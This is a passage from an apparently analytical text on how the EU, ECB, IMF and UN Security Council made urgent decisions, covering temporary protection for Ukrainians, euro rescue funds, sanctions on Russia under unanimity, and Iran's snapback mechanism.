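Under Article 122, ministers must work out the content of a measure during the crisis. For refugees, the EU had done most of that work in advance. Wars in the former Yugoslavia had driven hundreds of thousands of people into other European countries in the 1990s, and in July 2001 ministers unanimously adopted the Temporary Protection Directive. It requires member states to give people who flee in large numbers a residence permit, access to work, housing, medical care and schooling for their children, without a full asylum procedure for each person. The directive takes effect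 when the Council decides by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission, that a "mass influx" exists.

The Council did not activate the directive for more than twenty years. It did not do so in 2011, when Italy and Malta asked it to as people fled unrest in North Africa, or in 2015, when more than a million people reached Europe. In 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the directive.

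Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed activating the directive on 2 March, ministers agreed the next day, and the Council adopted the decision unanimously on 4 March, eight days after the invasion. By the end of September 2025, about 4.3 million people from Ukraine had temporary protection in the EU.

The existing directive saved time because ministers did not have to negotiate which rights refugees should have. It also gave the decision a firmer basis in consent than most uses of Article 122. Governments had agreed to the rules before they knew which war would trigger them, and countries that joined the EU later accepted the rules on entry. Parliament had given its opinion in 2001, although it could not block the directive. The directive had also been available in 2011 and 2015 but was not used then, and the difference in 2022 was that nearly every government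 wanted to help.

Ending the protection has been harder to settle. The directive provides for one year of protection, which can continue automatically for up to another year. The Council may then extend it "by up to one year" if the reasons for it persist. Ministers have done so four times, most recently on 30 July 2026, when they prolonged protection until 4 March 2028, six years after it began.

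İneli Ciğer (2026) argues in *What is wrong with the decision to exclude some Ukrainians* that these yearly extensions violate the directive. The Council evidently reads the provision as allowing repeated use. Without the extensions, millions of people would have had to apply for asylum or another status, so they are easy to defend on practical grounds even if the legal objection is sound.

The latest extension also narrows who qualifies. New arrivals from Ukraine must now prove that they have met their military obligations there or are exempt from them. İneli Ciğer considers this discriminatory because it mainly affects men aged 18 to 60. These men can still apply for asylum, but under the Council's decision, avoiding conscription does not by itself entitle them to it. People who already had protection on 30 July 2026 keep it as long as they maintain their status.

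## Rescue funds and central banks in the euro debt crisis

In the spring of 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford, the EU had no emergency tool comparable to the refugee law already in place when war broke out in Ukraine in 2022. EU treaties forbid member states to take on one another's debts, and forbid the European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro countries, to lend to governments. On 2 May the euro countries agreed to lend Greece €80 billion in bilateral loans, alongside €30 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The agreement calmed markets for only a few days, and investors began to treat Ireland and Portugal as the next to fail.

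### The weekend of 7 to 10 May 2010

The leaders of the euro countries met in Brussels on Friday 7 May. Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, told them that the whole currency area was in danger. Shortly before midnight, the leaders asked the Commission to propose a "stabilisation mechanism" for finance ministers to consider on Sunday, so that ministers could announce something before Asian markets opened on Monday. The request did not specify the fund's size or who would run it. *The €750 billion weekend*, part of a history that the ESM, the later permanent fund, compiled from interviews with participants, describes what followed.

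Benjamin Angel, a Commission official, wrote the first proposal between two and six o'clock on Saturday morning. It let the Commission borrow up to €60 billion against the EU budget and lend the money to countries in trouble. The legal basis was the second paragraph of Article 122, which covers difficulties beyond a member state's control. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation 2010/407* (2010) therefore says that borrowing conditions had worsened "beyond what can be explained by economic fundamentals". This claim was debatable because Greece had overspent for years. Ryvkin's *Saving the Euro* discusses economic mismanagement in Greece and Ireland as one of the legal difficulties.

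Everyone at the ministers' meeting knew that €60 billion was too little. The Commission wanted to borrow much more, with guarantees from member states, but Germany and several other governments refused. Maarten Verwey, a Dutch finance official, recalled that Germany objected to guaranteeing the Commission, rather than to guarantees as such, because the Commission would then have controlled the fund.

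The talks were deadlocked after midnight on Sunday when Verwey suggested a special purpose vehicle, a company that the euro countries would set up for this one task. The Commission would not control it, it would expire after three years, and each country would guarantee only its own share of the borrowing. Verwey put the idea to the German delegation, which accepted it. The amount was partly an accident, because Thomas Wieser, an Austrian official, thought €200 billion would be enough but asked for €400 billion, expecting others to halve it. Nobody did, and ministers added €40 billion so that the new vehicle and the smaller fund would together reach a round €500 billion.

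The same ministers had to act in three legal capacities that night. According to the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions of the Extraordinary Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2010), the Council adopted the regulation on the small fund, the representatives of the euro governments committed themselves to the company, and the representatives of all 27 EU governments allowed the Commission to work for it. Ministers also expected the IMF to add at least half as much as the Europeans, which brought the headline total to €750 billion.

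The ministers had agreed on the larger fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), in little more than two days, but it could not yet lend. A notary registered it as a company in Luxembourg on 7 June. Luxembourg was at first the only shareholder and put in €31,000, according to the ESM's *All eyes on Luxembourg*. The fund could issue bonds only once countries responsible for 90% of the guarantees had confirmed them. Italy's confirmation took the total past 90% on 4 August (EFSF, 2010), 86 days after the ministers' agreement. The delay did little harm because no country asked the fund for money until Ireland did in November.

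On Thursday 6 May 2010, Trichet told journalists that the ECB's Governing Council had not discussed buying government bonds. On Sunday the Council decided to buy them, and on Monday the ECB (2010) announced the decision, saying it aimed to repair markets that no longer passed on its interest rate policy. It would buy the bonds from investors, not directly from governments. Trichet later said that the ECB could intervene at once, whereas governments still had to build their rescue fund. The programme eventually covered bonds of Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. Axel Weber, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly criticised it within days.

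In December 2010 EU leaders agreed to stop using Article 122(2), the legal basis for the small fund, to protect the stability of the euro area, according to the European Policy Centre's *Adding pieces to the European economic governance puzzle*. But the fund's regulation stayed in force, and in July 2015 ministers used it to lend Greece €7.16 billion for a few weeks while they negotiated a larger rescue. The United Kingdom and other countries outside the euro had objected to bearing the risk, and they obtained a guarantee against losses.

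### A permanent fund outside EU law

The leaders then wanted a permanent fund. In December 2010 they agreed to add a sentence to the EU treaties allowing the euro countries to set up a stability mechanism and requiring strict conditions on its loans. They created the fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), by a separate treaty among themselves. Vítor Gaspar, a former Portuguese finance minister, told the ESM that founding a new EU institution would have taken much longer. Marco Buti, a senior Commission official, added that the separate treaty gave governments and parliaments more control over the fund and a "capacity to stop" it.

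The first ESM treaty, which ministers signed in July 2011, required unanimity for every loan. In December leaders added an emergency vote, and ministers signed the revised treaty in February 2012. The *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026), as it has stood since Bulgaria joined, sets out the following steps for a loan.

1. A member asks for support. The Commission, working with the ECB, assesses the risk to the euro area, whether the member's debt is sustainable and how much money it needs.
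2. The Board of Governors, made up of the members' finance ministers, normally decides by "mutual agreement", meaning unanimity, which an abstention does not block.
3. The emergency vote replaces unanimity if the Commission and the ECB both conclude that failing to decide urgently would threaten "the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area". The loan then needs 85% of the votes cast. Each member's votes match its share of the fund's capital.
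4. The ESM moves money from its ordinary reserves or its paid-in capital into a separate emergency reserve fund, as a buffer against losses on that loan.

Two institutions outside the ESM judge whether the trigger has occurred. Either can prevent an emergency vote by disagreeing, but neither can approve the loan. The emergency vote also covers the mandate to negotiate a borrower's conditions and later decisions on paying out the money. Increasing the fund's capital, changing its list of lending instruments and admitting a new member still require unanimity.

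The buffer protects an outvoted country less than it may seem to. The treaty does not specify its size, and the money comes from reserves and capital that belong to all the members, including those that voted no. If losses exceeded the money the fund held, its managing director could call for more of the promised capital without a vote, and members would have seven days to pay. A separate rule limits each member's liability to its share of the capital, which for Slovakia is €6.9 billion, including €0.8 billion already paid in.

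### Who can still block a loan

Opponents need more than 15% of the votes cast to block an emergency loan. The ESM published the shares below when Bulgaria became its 21st member in June 2026.

| Member | Share of votes | Able to block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.51% | Yes |
| France | 19.91% | Yes |
| Italy | 17.49% | Yes |
| Spain | 11.62% | No |
| Netherlands | 5.58% | No |
| Belgium | 3.40% | No |
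| The other 15 members together | 15.49% | Only if nearly all of them object |

Eighteen of the 21 members lose their veto. Spain could still block a decision with one large enough partner. Belgium would bring it to 15.02%, barely enough, but Greece only to 14.37%, which is too little. Without Spain or any of the big three, blocking would take at least five countries. Finland, the Netherlands, Austria, Slovakia, Slovenia and the three Baltic states, which have often been wary of rescue loans, together hold only 12.5%.

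These figures assume that everyone votes. The threshold applies to votes cast, so if abstentions do not count, each remaining vote weighs more. If Germany abstained, for example, Spain's share of the votes cast would rise to 15.8%, enough for a veto.

Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, would support the ESM only if his country had a veto. He said in the ESM's *Meeting at the opera* that he had to answer to parliament for German taxpayers' money and that nobody could relieve him of that responsibility. A Slovak or Estonian minister could say the same, which is the strongest objection to the 85% rule. Fernando Teixeira dos Santos, Portugal's finance minister until mid-2011, defended the rule from a borrower's position because under unanimity any member could delay or refuse a rescue and worsen the crisis.

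The ESM has never used its emergency vote. Angel said so in the same history, which the ESM published in 2019, after making the last payments under all three of its programmes, for Spain, Cyprus and Greece. It has not started another programme since. Its accounts for 2025 also show no emergency reserve fund, which the treaty would have required it to create if it had used the vote (ESM 2026).

All three programmes therefore had the consent or abstention of every member, and none was quick. Greece applied on 8 July 2015 and received approval on 19 August, six weeks later. Cyprus applied in June 2012 and waited ten months. Negotiating conditions with the borrower took up much of that time, and the emergency vote would not have shortened those negotiations.

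In 2017 the Commission proposed making 85% the normal threshold for granting support, according to a document on the Dutch senate's website, but governments kept unanimity as the rule. Schäuble had given a reason to seek unanimity even where a majority could act. He said that small members had found the Greek programme hard to justify at home, and that support from every member met one important condition for political acceptance.

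### Parliaments that set the pace

The euro rescue funds still needed national approval, whether they were set up as a Luxembourg company, like the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), or by a new treaty. In July 2011 euro leaders agreed to enlarge the EFSF's guarantees and let it buy bonds, and all 17 euro countries had to ratify the change. Slovakia was the last to ratify it. Freedom and Solidarity, a junior party in its coalition government, refused to support the bill, arguing that Slovaks should not pay for the debts of richer countries.

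Prime Minister Iveta Radičová tied the bill to a vote of confidence on 11 October and lost. The opposition party Smer then agreed to support the enlargement in exchange for early elections, and parliament passed it on 13 October, twelve weeks after the leaders' agreement. Slovakia, with about 1% of the guarantees, had delayed the enlargement for every country, though only by a couple of days after the other sixteen had approved it. Radičová's party lost the election the following March.

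After the True Finns, a party opposed to the rescues, won 19% of the vote in April 2011, Finland's new government demanded collateral from countries receiving aid as a condition of its consent. If every lender had done the same, borrowers would have had to tie up much of the aid as collateral.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed challenges to the first Greek loans and the EFSF on 7 September 2011. But it held that the government needed the consent of parliament, or at least of its budget committee, before taking part in large rescues. Parliament then tried to create an emergency procedure under which nine members of the budget committee would decide urgent or confidential cases for the whole chamber. Two members of parliament sued, and in February 2012 the court struck down most of the procedure because it shut the other members out of budget decisions. The court allowed the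 panel to decide only on purchases of bonds already on the market, where a leak could defeat the purpose.

Even under the emergency procedure, a loan needs 85% of the vote, which is impossible without Germany, so the other members must still wait for the German parliament. They can approve a loan without Estonia if its parliament is still debating.

A single country can still block changes to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) itself. In early 2021 the members signed a reform that would let the ESM lend to the EU's fund for winding up failing banks. The unratified text, the ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2021), sets a target of 12 hours for deciding on such a loan, or 24 in exceptional cases. The Italian parliament voted against ratification in December 2023, as the ESM (2023) noted with regret. By May 2026, more than five years after the signing, Italy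 was the only member that had not ratified, and Eunews reported that the others had given up pressing it to do so before its 2027 election.

### What the courts decided about the ESM

Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Indrek Teder, challenged the ESM's emergency vote before the fund opened. His office reviews whether laws are constitutional, and he argued that the vote violated the Estonian constitution, according to the IOI, an international association of ombudsmen. The vote allowed other countries to commit Estonian money, up to about €1.3 billion at the time, against the will of the Estonian parliament.

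The Supreme Court rejected his request on 12 July 2012 by ten votes to nine. The majority accepted that the emergency vote restricted parliament's power over the budget and, with it, Estonia's sovereignty, but found the restriction proportionate because Estonia also depended on a stable euro area. They thought unanimity would protect that stability less well, because one state could block a rescue that all needed.

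Germany's constitutional court faced a different problem, because Germany had kept its veto. On 12 September 2012 it allowed ratification to proceed on two conditions. Germany's liability could not exceed €190 billion without the consent of its representative, and the ESM's secrecy rules could not keep information from the German parliament. The members confirmed both points in a joint declaration, and the treaty took effect on 27 September, nearly three months later than leaders had planned.

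Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, brought the broadest challenge, arguing that the ESM broke the no-bailout clause and that governments had set it up before the amendment authorising it was in force. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against him on 27 November 2012. It held that the clause allows a loan if the borrower stays responsible for its own debts and the loan's conditions push it towards sound budgets. It also held that states could conclude the treaty before the amendment was in force, because the amendment only confirmed a power they already had.

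The judges added that governments were not applying EU law when they created the ESM, so the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not bind them. This troubled critics of the rescues, because the conditions on ESM loans could include cuts to wages and pensions. Acting outside the EU framework had given the states speed and control, but it left people affected by the cuts with less legal protection.

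### Why the central bank could act in 2012

By July 2012 investors were demanding more than 7% to lend to Spain for ten years, partly because they feared that the euro would break up. The ESM was still awaiting a ruling from the German court, and the EFSF was too small to rescue both Spain and Italy. On 26 July Mario Draghi, Trichet's successor, said in London that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On 6 September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme to buy the bonds of countries in difficulty without setting a limit in advance.

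The ECB could act because its decisions did not need governments' consent. Its Governing Council consists of the bank's executive board and the heads of the euro countries' central banks. It decides by simple majority, and in 2012 each member had one vote, so the Bundesbank's president had no more voting power than the governor of Malta's central bank. The treaties forbid members to take instructions from governments. The bank also creates the money it spends, so it needed no guarantees or ratification. Member states had agreed to these arrangements when they designed the euro in the early 1990s, which makes the ECB an unusually broad case of advance delegation.

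The ECB nevertheless agreed to buy a country's bonds only if that country had a programme with the governments' rescue funds, the ESM or EFSF, and kept to its conditions. The ECB could make this promise by a single majority vote, but the first purchase would have depended on a decision that normally needed unanimity among finance ministers. Spanish borrowing costs fell below 6% in September, and the ECB has not bought any bonds under the programme. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had publicly supported preserving the euro the day after Draghi's speech, which probably made his promise more believable.

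Jens Weidmann, who had succeeded Weber at the Bundesbank, cast the only vote against. He regarded the purchases as close to financing governments by printing money, and he worried that cheap borrowing would weaken governments' incentive to reform. He also argued that the purchases could shift large risks between the taxpayers of different countries, and that only elected parliaments should make such decisions. The conditions partly address the concern about reform, but his point about taxpayers is harder to dismiss, because a central bank's losses reduce the profits it pays to governments, and no parliament had voted on this risk.

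Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the German parliament, and thousands of others challenged the programme in the Federal Constitutional Court. In January 2014 a majority of the judges found that the ECB had probably exceeded its mandate. They thought the programme was economic policy, which belongs to governments, because it chose particular countries and copied the ESM's conditions, the same conditions that had reassured governments. The court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice for the first time.

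The EU court upheld the ECB's bond-buying programme in the *Gauweiler* ruling of June 2015. It accepted that the programme aimed to make interest rate policy work across the whole euro area, and that its effects on government finances did not make it economic policy. But the ECB could not let governments or investors be certain that it would buy particular bonds. The German court accepted the ruling a year later, subject to those limits. In 2020 it refused to follow an EU ruling on a different ECB bond programme, saying that nobody had properly weighed that programme's economic side effects. The German parliament settled the dispute within two months by declaring itself satisfied with the ECB's explanations.

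### The IMF's exception for Greece

The IMF changed its rules on the same Sunday that European ministers were arguing in Brussels. It had adopted strict criteria for unusually large loans in 2002, after lending heavily to countries that later defaulted. One required the borrower's debt to be sustainable "with high probability". If it was not, the country was expected to seek relief from its creditors first, so that the IMF's money would not simply pay off earlier lenders.

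The IMF's staff could not say that Greece met this test. European governments and the ECB firmly opposed making bondholders take losses, which they feared would spread panic to other countries and their banks. The staff therefore proposed an exception for cases with a high risk of "international systemic spillover effects". They included it in the paper on the Greek loan instead of proposing it separately to the Executive Board, which represents the member countries. When the Board approved the €30 billion loan on 9 May 2010, it also approved the exception. The IMF soon used it again for Ireland and Portugal.

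The case for the exception was that the alternatives looked worse. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had collapsed less than two years earlier, and French and German banks held large amounts of Greek debt. Greece also had bonds to repay on 19 May, which left no time to negotiate with thousands of creditors.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office did not accept that this excused the procedure. Its 2016 report on the Greek, Irish and Portuguese programmes found that the change had bypassed the careful review such decisions normally receive, and that the IMF had followed its rule on involving the Board early only in a perfunctory way. IMF staff had conceded in 2013 that the delay in restructuring gave private creditors time to reduce their holdings and left more of the debt with taxpayers. When Greece restructured in March 2012, private investors gave up more than half of the face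 value of their bonds.

The Board repealed the exception in January 2016, nearly six years after adopting it. The US Congress had helped bring this about by making repeal a condition of its approval for a long-delayed reform of the IMF's finances. Under the replacement rule, a country whose debt is in the uncertain middle range can still get a large loan, but its other creditors usually have to contribute, for example by waiting longer for repayment.

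## Sanctions under unanimity, and sanctions that return automatically

During the debt crisis, euro governments could often set up a fund or hold a vote that a reluctant member could not block. A holdout is harder to bypass on EU sanctions, because all 27 governments must agree to impose them and agree again every few months to keep them. In 2015 the UN Security Council did the opposite with Iran, lifting its sanctions on terms that let a single government bring them back.

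### How the EU imposes sanctions

1. The High Representative drafts a proposal, usually with the Commission. For the packages against Russia, the Commission did much of the drafting and sounded out ambassadors in small groups first.
2. National diplomats negotiate the text in a working group, and ambassadors settle whatever remains in dispute.
3. The Council adopts a foreign-policy decision by unanimity. Governments can carry out a travel ban or an arms embargo on the basis of this decision alone.
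4. For asset freezes and limits on trade or finance, the Council also adopts a regulation, which binds companies and individuals directly. A qualified majority is enough for the regulation, but the unanimous decision has to come first, so the majority vote is no help against a holdout.
5. National customs officers, financial supervisors and prosecutors enforce the measures.
6. The decision expires on a set date unless the Council renews it unanimously. The main sanctions on Russia have run for six months at a time, with one date for trade and finance and another for the list of people and organisations.

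In March 2025 Hungary threatened to let the EU's whole sanctions list lapse, which would have unfrozen the assets of more than 2,000 people and organisations. The Council renewed the list after removing four people, including Russia's sports minister. A sunset clause combined with unanimity lets one member demand concessions in return for renewing a measure that the others still want.

### Nineteen packages against Russia

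The EU adopted nineteen numbered sanctions packages between February 2022 and October 2025. The table shows the number of days from the Commission's draft, or from the first public announcement for the earliest packages, to adoption by the Council. Some figures are approximate because the Commission did not always announce when it sent its draft to governments.

| Package | Draft or announcement | Adopted | Days | Notable content |
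|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 Feb 2022 | 23 Feb 2022 | 1 | Trade with occupied Donetsk and Luhansk |
| 2 | 24 Feb 2022 | 25 Feb 2022 | 1 | Banks, aviation, Vladimir Putin's assets |
| 3 | 26 Feb 2022 | 28 Feb and 2 Mar 2022 | 2 to 4 | Central bank, SWIFT payment messages |
| 4 | 11 Mar 2022 | 15 Mar 2022 | 4 | Steel, luxury goods |
| 5 | 5 Apr 2022 | 8 Apr 2022 | 3 | Coal |
| 6 | 4 May 2022 | 3 June 2022 | 30 | Oil |
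| 7 | 15 July 2022 | 21 July 2022 | 6 | Gold |
| 8 | 28 Sept 2022 | 6 Oct 2022 | 8 | Legal basis for an oil price cap |
| 9 | 7 Dec 2022 | 16 Dec 2022 | 9 | Drone engines, more banks |
| 10 | 15 Feb 2023 | 25 Feb 2023 | 10 | Electronics, machine parts |
| 11 | Early May 2023 | 23 June 2023 | About 49 | Evasion through other countries |
| 12 | 15 Nov 2023 | 18 Dec 2023 | 33 | Diamonds |
| 13 | Early Feb 2024 | 23 Feb 2024 | About 16 | Nearly 200 new names |
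| 14 | Early May 2024 | 24 June 2024 | About 47 | Reshipping of liquefied gas |
| 15 | Late Nov 2024 | 16 Dec 2024 | About 20 | Tankers that evade the price cap |
| 16 | Late Jan 2025 | 24 Feb 2025 | About 27 | Aluminium |
| 17 | Early May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | About 14 | Nearly 200 more tankers |
| 18 | 10 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 38 | Lower oil price cap |
| 19 | 19 Sept 2025 | 23 Oct 2025 | 34 | Liquefied gas imports |

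None of the first five packages took more than four days. The median for the next fourteen was a little over three weeks.

The early speed owed much to preparation not included in the table. Commission officials had spent the winter preparing options with the US government while Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, and in December 2021 EU leaders had publicly warned Russia of "massive consequences". When Russia invaded, ministers chose from existing drafts. They were also shocked, and no government wanted to be the holdout while Russian columns approached Kyiv.

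The time taken to adopt the later packages varied rather than rising steadily. The seventh to tenth each took ten days or less, while the sixth, eleventh, twelfth, fourteenth, eighteenth and nineteenth each took a month or more. Most of those six affected fuel, or a trade that mattered to particular members. Belgium, home to Antwerp's diamond exchanges, had resisted a ban on Russian diamonds until the G7 agreed to act together. Greece, whose shipowners carry a lot of Russian oil, had reservations about several measures on tankers. By 2023 the EU had already adopted most of the sanctions that cost its own members little.

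Symbolic deadlines seem to speed up adoption. The tenth, thirteenth and sixteenth packages, all timed for anniversaries of the invasion, took between 10 and about 27 days. But the twentieth, which the Commission proposed on 6 February 2026, missed the fourth anniversary. Hungary blocked it on 23 February because Russian oil had stopped arriving through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine.

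### The price of the oil embargo

Hungary could import that oil because of a concession it had won in 2022. On 4 May 2022, the Commission proposed banning all Russian crude oil within six months and refined products by the end of the year. The proposal gave Hungary and Slovakia, which are landlocked and ran refineries built for Russian crude, about an extra year.

Hungary refused. Its foreign minister said that converting the country's energy system would cost €15 billion to €18 billion, and Orbán compared the proposal to a nuclear bomb dropped on the Hungarian economy. Greece, Cyprus and Malta objected to a ban on EU ships carrying Russian oil to other parts of the world. The Commission dropped that ban but kept one on insuring and financing such shipments. Bulgaria got permission to import Russian crude by sea until the end of 2024.

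EU leaders settled the main dispute at a summit on the night of 30 May by exempting oil that arrived by pipeline. They called the exemption temporary but gave it no end date. About two thirds of the EU's Russian oil came by sea, and Germany and Poland promised to give up pipeline oil as well, so leaders expected the embargo to cover about 90% of imports by the end of the year.

Two days later, when ambassadors met to approve the legal text, Hungary also demanded that the EU drop Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and a supporter of the war, from the list of people to be sanctioned. The other member states gave way, and the Council adopted the package on 3 June.

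The exemption for pipeline oil was reasonable, since Hungary could not have replaced its supply within six months. But it had no end date, so Hungary had little reason to prepare for losing it. Hungary bought about 61% of its crude from Russia in 2021 and about 86% in 2024. This dependence then gave Orbán a grievance to link to the twentieth package and to the €90 billion loan for Ukraine. Kirill's removal from the list, which had nothing to do with Hungary's energy supply, shows how a holdout that has gained one concession can ask for another while the other members are anxious to finish.

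Other governments have used sanctions talks in the same way. Greece and Hungary delayed the eleventh package partly because Ukraine had named some of their companies as sponsors of the war. Slovakia held up the eighteenth for weeks over a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas, and lifted its objection after the Commission gave it written assurances on gas supplies and prices.

That gas plan also suggests that majority voting does not guarantee speed. The EU passed it as ordinary trade and energy legislation, with the European Parliament taking part, and Hungary and Slovakia voted against it but could not block it. The law took just over seven months from proposal to adoption in January 2026, longer than any of the nineteen sanctions packages.

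### Abstaining, or leaving the room

Under the EU treaties, a government that does not support a foreign policy decision can let it pass by abstaining. If it also makes a formal declaration, a practice known as constructive abstention, it does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

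Cyprus made the first declaration of this kind in 2008, when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, which Cyprus does not recognise. In October 2022 Hungary used one to stay out of a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers, which went ahead without it.

Both decisions concerned missions, for which other countries could supply the people and the money. Trade sanctions are harder to combine with an opt-out, because banned goods could enter through the abstaining country and then circulate freely in the rest of the EU. A government must also be willing to let the others proceed, and one that is holding out for a concession gives up its bargaining power by abstaining.

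On 14 December 2023 EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and Moldova. Orbán had said for weeks that he would refuse. After some hours of discussion the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, suggested that Orbán step outside for a coffee, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks while he was gone. Orbán then called it a bad decision and said Hungary had not wanted to take part in it.

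Orbán let the decision pass without endorsing it, as Greece had done over Kosovo in 1999. This was not constructive abstention in the treaty's sense, since the decision was about enlargement and he made no formal declaration. A few hours later he blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, which leaders approved only on 1 February 2024.

The day before the summit, the Commission had released about €10 billion of EU funds that it had withheld from Hungary over the independence of its courts, saying that Hungary had carried out the necessary reforms. The European Parliament suspected a bargain and took the Commission to court. Nobody has shown that the Commission released the money in exchange for Orbán's absence, but it had difficulty persuading outsiders that the two decisions were separate because of the timing.

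### The dispute over the veto in 2026

According to Hürriyet Daily News, the eleven governments that wrote to the High Representative on 1 September 2026 wanted EU governments to abstain constructively more often, stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes, and examine treaty clauses that allow a move to majority voting in selected cases. The signatories were Germany, France, Spain, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. Together they have more than 60% of the EU's population but are fewer than half its members, so they could not have carried even an ordinary qualified majority vote by themselves.

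The Commission took up the same idea on 6 October in "Preparing for a wider Union", a communication mainly about admitting new members. It recommended using passerelle clauses, treaty provisions that let governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting without rewriting the treaties. It named sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy as candidates, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). The communication is not legally binding (The New Union Post, *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews*, 2026).

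Two such clauses matter here. The foreign policy clause requires a unanimous decision by EU leaders and excludes anything with military or defence implications. The general clause also requires that no national parliament object, according to Eunews. Parliament had suggested another approach, redefining the qualified majority so that the most delicate decisions would need a higher threshold. The European Commission (2026) replied that this would require a treaty change.

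The communication also mentions two safeguards for countries that might lose a vote, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026). One is an "emergency brake". The treaties already contain one for the few foreign-policy decisions that ministers can take by majority. A government may oppose a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and the question can then go to the EU's leaders, who decide unanimously. Such a brake restores the veto but makes a government justify it in public. Orbán would probably have used it against oil sanctions in 2022, but he would have found it harder to justify blocking sanctions on Patriarch Kirill as a vital Hungarian interest.

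The other safeguard, the Ioannina mechanism, lets a group of governments that is too small to block a decision ask for more discussion. It is named after the Greek town where ministers agreed on its first version in 1994. Governments with about 19% of the EU's population can invoke it, which is 55% of the share needed for a blocking minority. Hungary and Slovakia would fall far short by themselves. They could have invoked it over the freeze of Russian central bank assets if Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta had joined them, but they would have gained only more time for discussion.

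The Commission went further for future members. It suggested that their accession treaties could include a clause, valid for 15 years, letting the EU suspend a country's voting rights in the Council if it seriously breached EU values. Spieker (2026) objected in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union* that this would hold new members to stricter rules than existing ones and so violate the equality of member states. The clause would also do nothing about an existing member that blocks a decision.

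Supporters of the veto doubt that voting rules are the problem. Marieke Ehlers, a member of the European Parliament from the Dutch nationalist Party for Freedom, argued that national differences would survive any change of procedure. "Portugal will never see Ukraine the same way Poland does," she said, according to The European Conservative's *Pro-Ukraine Member States Explore Ways To Admit New Countries*. The argument is especially strong for sanctions, because national authorities enforce them and their costs fall unevenly. A government outvoted on oil sanctions could understaff its customs service, and its voters would be paying for a policy their representatives had rejected.

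This argument supports a veto over measures that would hurt the objecting country more than the others. It is a much weaker defence of vetoes used to extract something unrelated, the practice the eleven governments singled out. Reformers cannot easily write a voting rule that allows the first kind of veto but not the second. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Enlargement* describes unanimity as "both a shield and a choke point" and discusses a narrower change, in which majority voting would cover only some decisions, such as additions to sanctions lists. Governments could then still veto an oil ban, but not the addition of a tanker or a patriarch to an existing list.

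Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, thinks the cautious options are inadequate. In *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026), he expected the Commission to argue for more abstention and predicted that this would not keep the EU's institutions working as more countries joined. *Future of the European Union* (Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai, 2026), a study of the reform options, found that governments remain divided. EU leaders discussed enlargement and reform on 15 and 16 October, but nothing in their conclusions pointed to a change of approach, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026).

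### What Hungary's election changed

Many governments had put off the question of the veto until Hungary's election in April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Unlock the veto deadlock to secure Europe’s enlargement*. Orbán's defeat removed the EU's most persistent holdout without any change to the rules. Within two months, Hungary had lifted its block on military aid money for Ukraine. Orbán's government had also blocked the opening of the first group of chapters in Ukraine's membership talks. By mid-October, Ukraine and Moldova were nine chapters away from the final stage, according to The New Union Post.

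These changes support the view that the main obstacle was one government's policy. The procedure is still a concern, because the EU had to wait for an election in one country before it could decide matters that affected every member. Slovenia's veto over Israeli settlements in September showed how soon another government could block decisions as Hungary had. The new Hungarian government did not sign the letter of the eleven, and neither did Italy or Poland.

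### A veto that works the other way

When members of a consensus body cannot agree, its rules determine the outcome. EU sanctions lapse, while the snapback that the Security Council devised for Iran brings sanctions back.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, and they knew that Russia or China could veto any new resolution. All fifteen members of the Security Council therefore voted for resolution 2231, which ended the earlier sanctions on the following conditions.

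1. Any state that takes part in the nuclear agreement may notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance of the commitments in it. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. The Council has to vote within those 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto.
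4. If the Council does not adopt it in time, the old sanctions apply again once the 30 days have passed.

A permanent member can therefore use its veto only against continued relief. Russia and China had consented to this in advance, so the procedure has a stronger claim to input legitimacy than most emergency measures. Under a sunset clause, the resolution would expire and the old sanctions would end permanently if nobody used the snapback by 18 October 2025.

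The first attempt to use the snapback mechanism against Iran failed because Security Council members disputed whether the United States was entitled to trigger it. President Trump had taken the United States out of the nuclear agreement in May 2018. In August 2020 his administration nevertheless notified the Council, arguing that it still had the right to do so because resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act. The United States announced in September that UN sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them.

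### Thirty days in 2025

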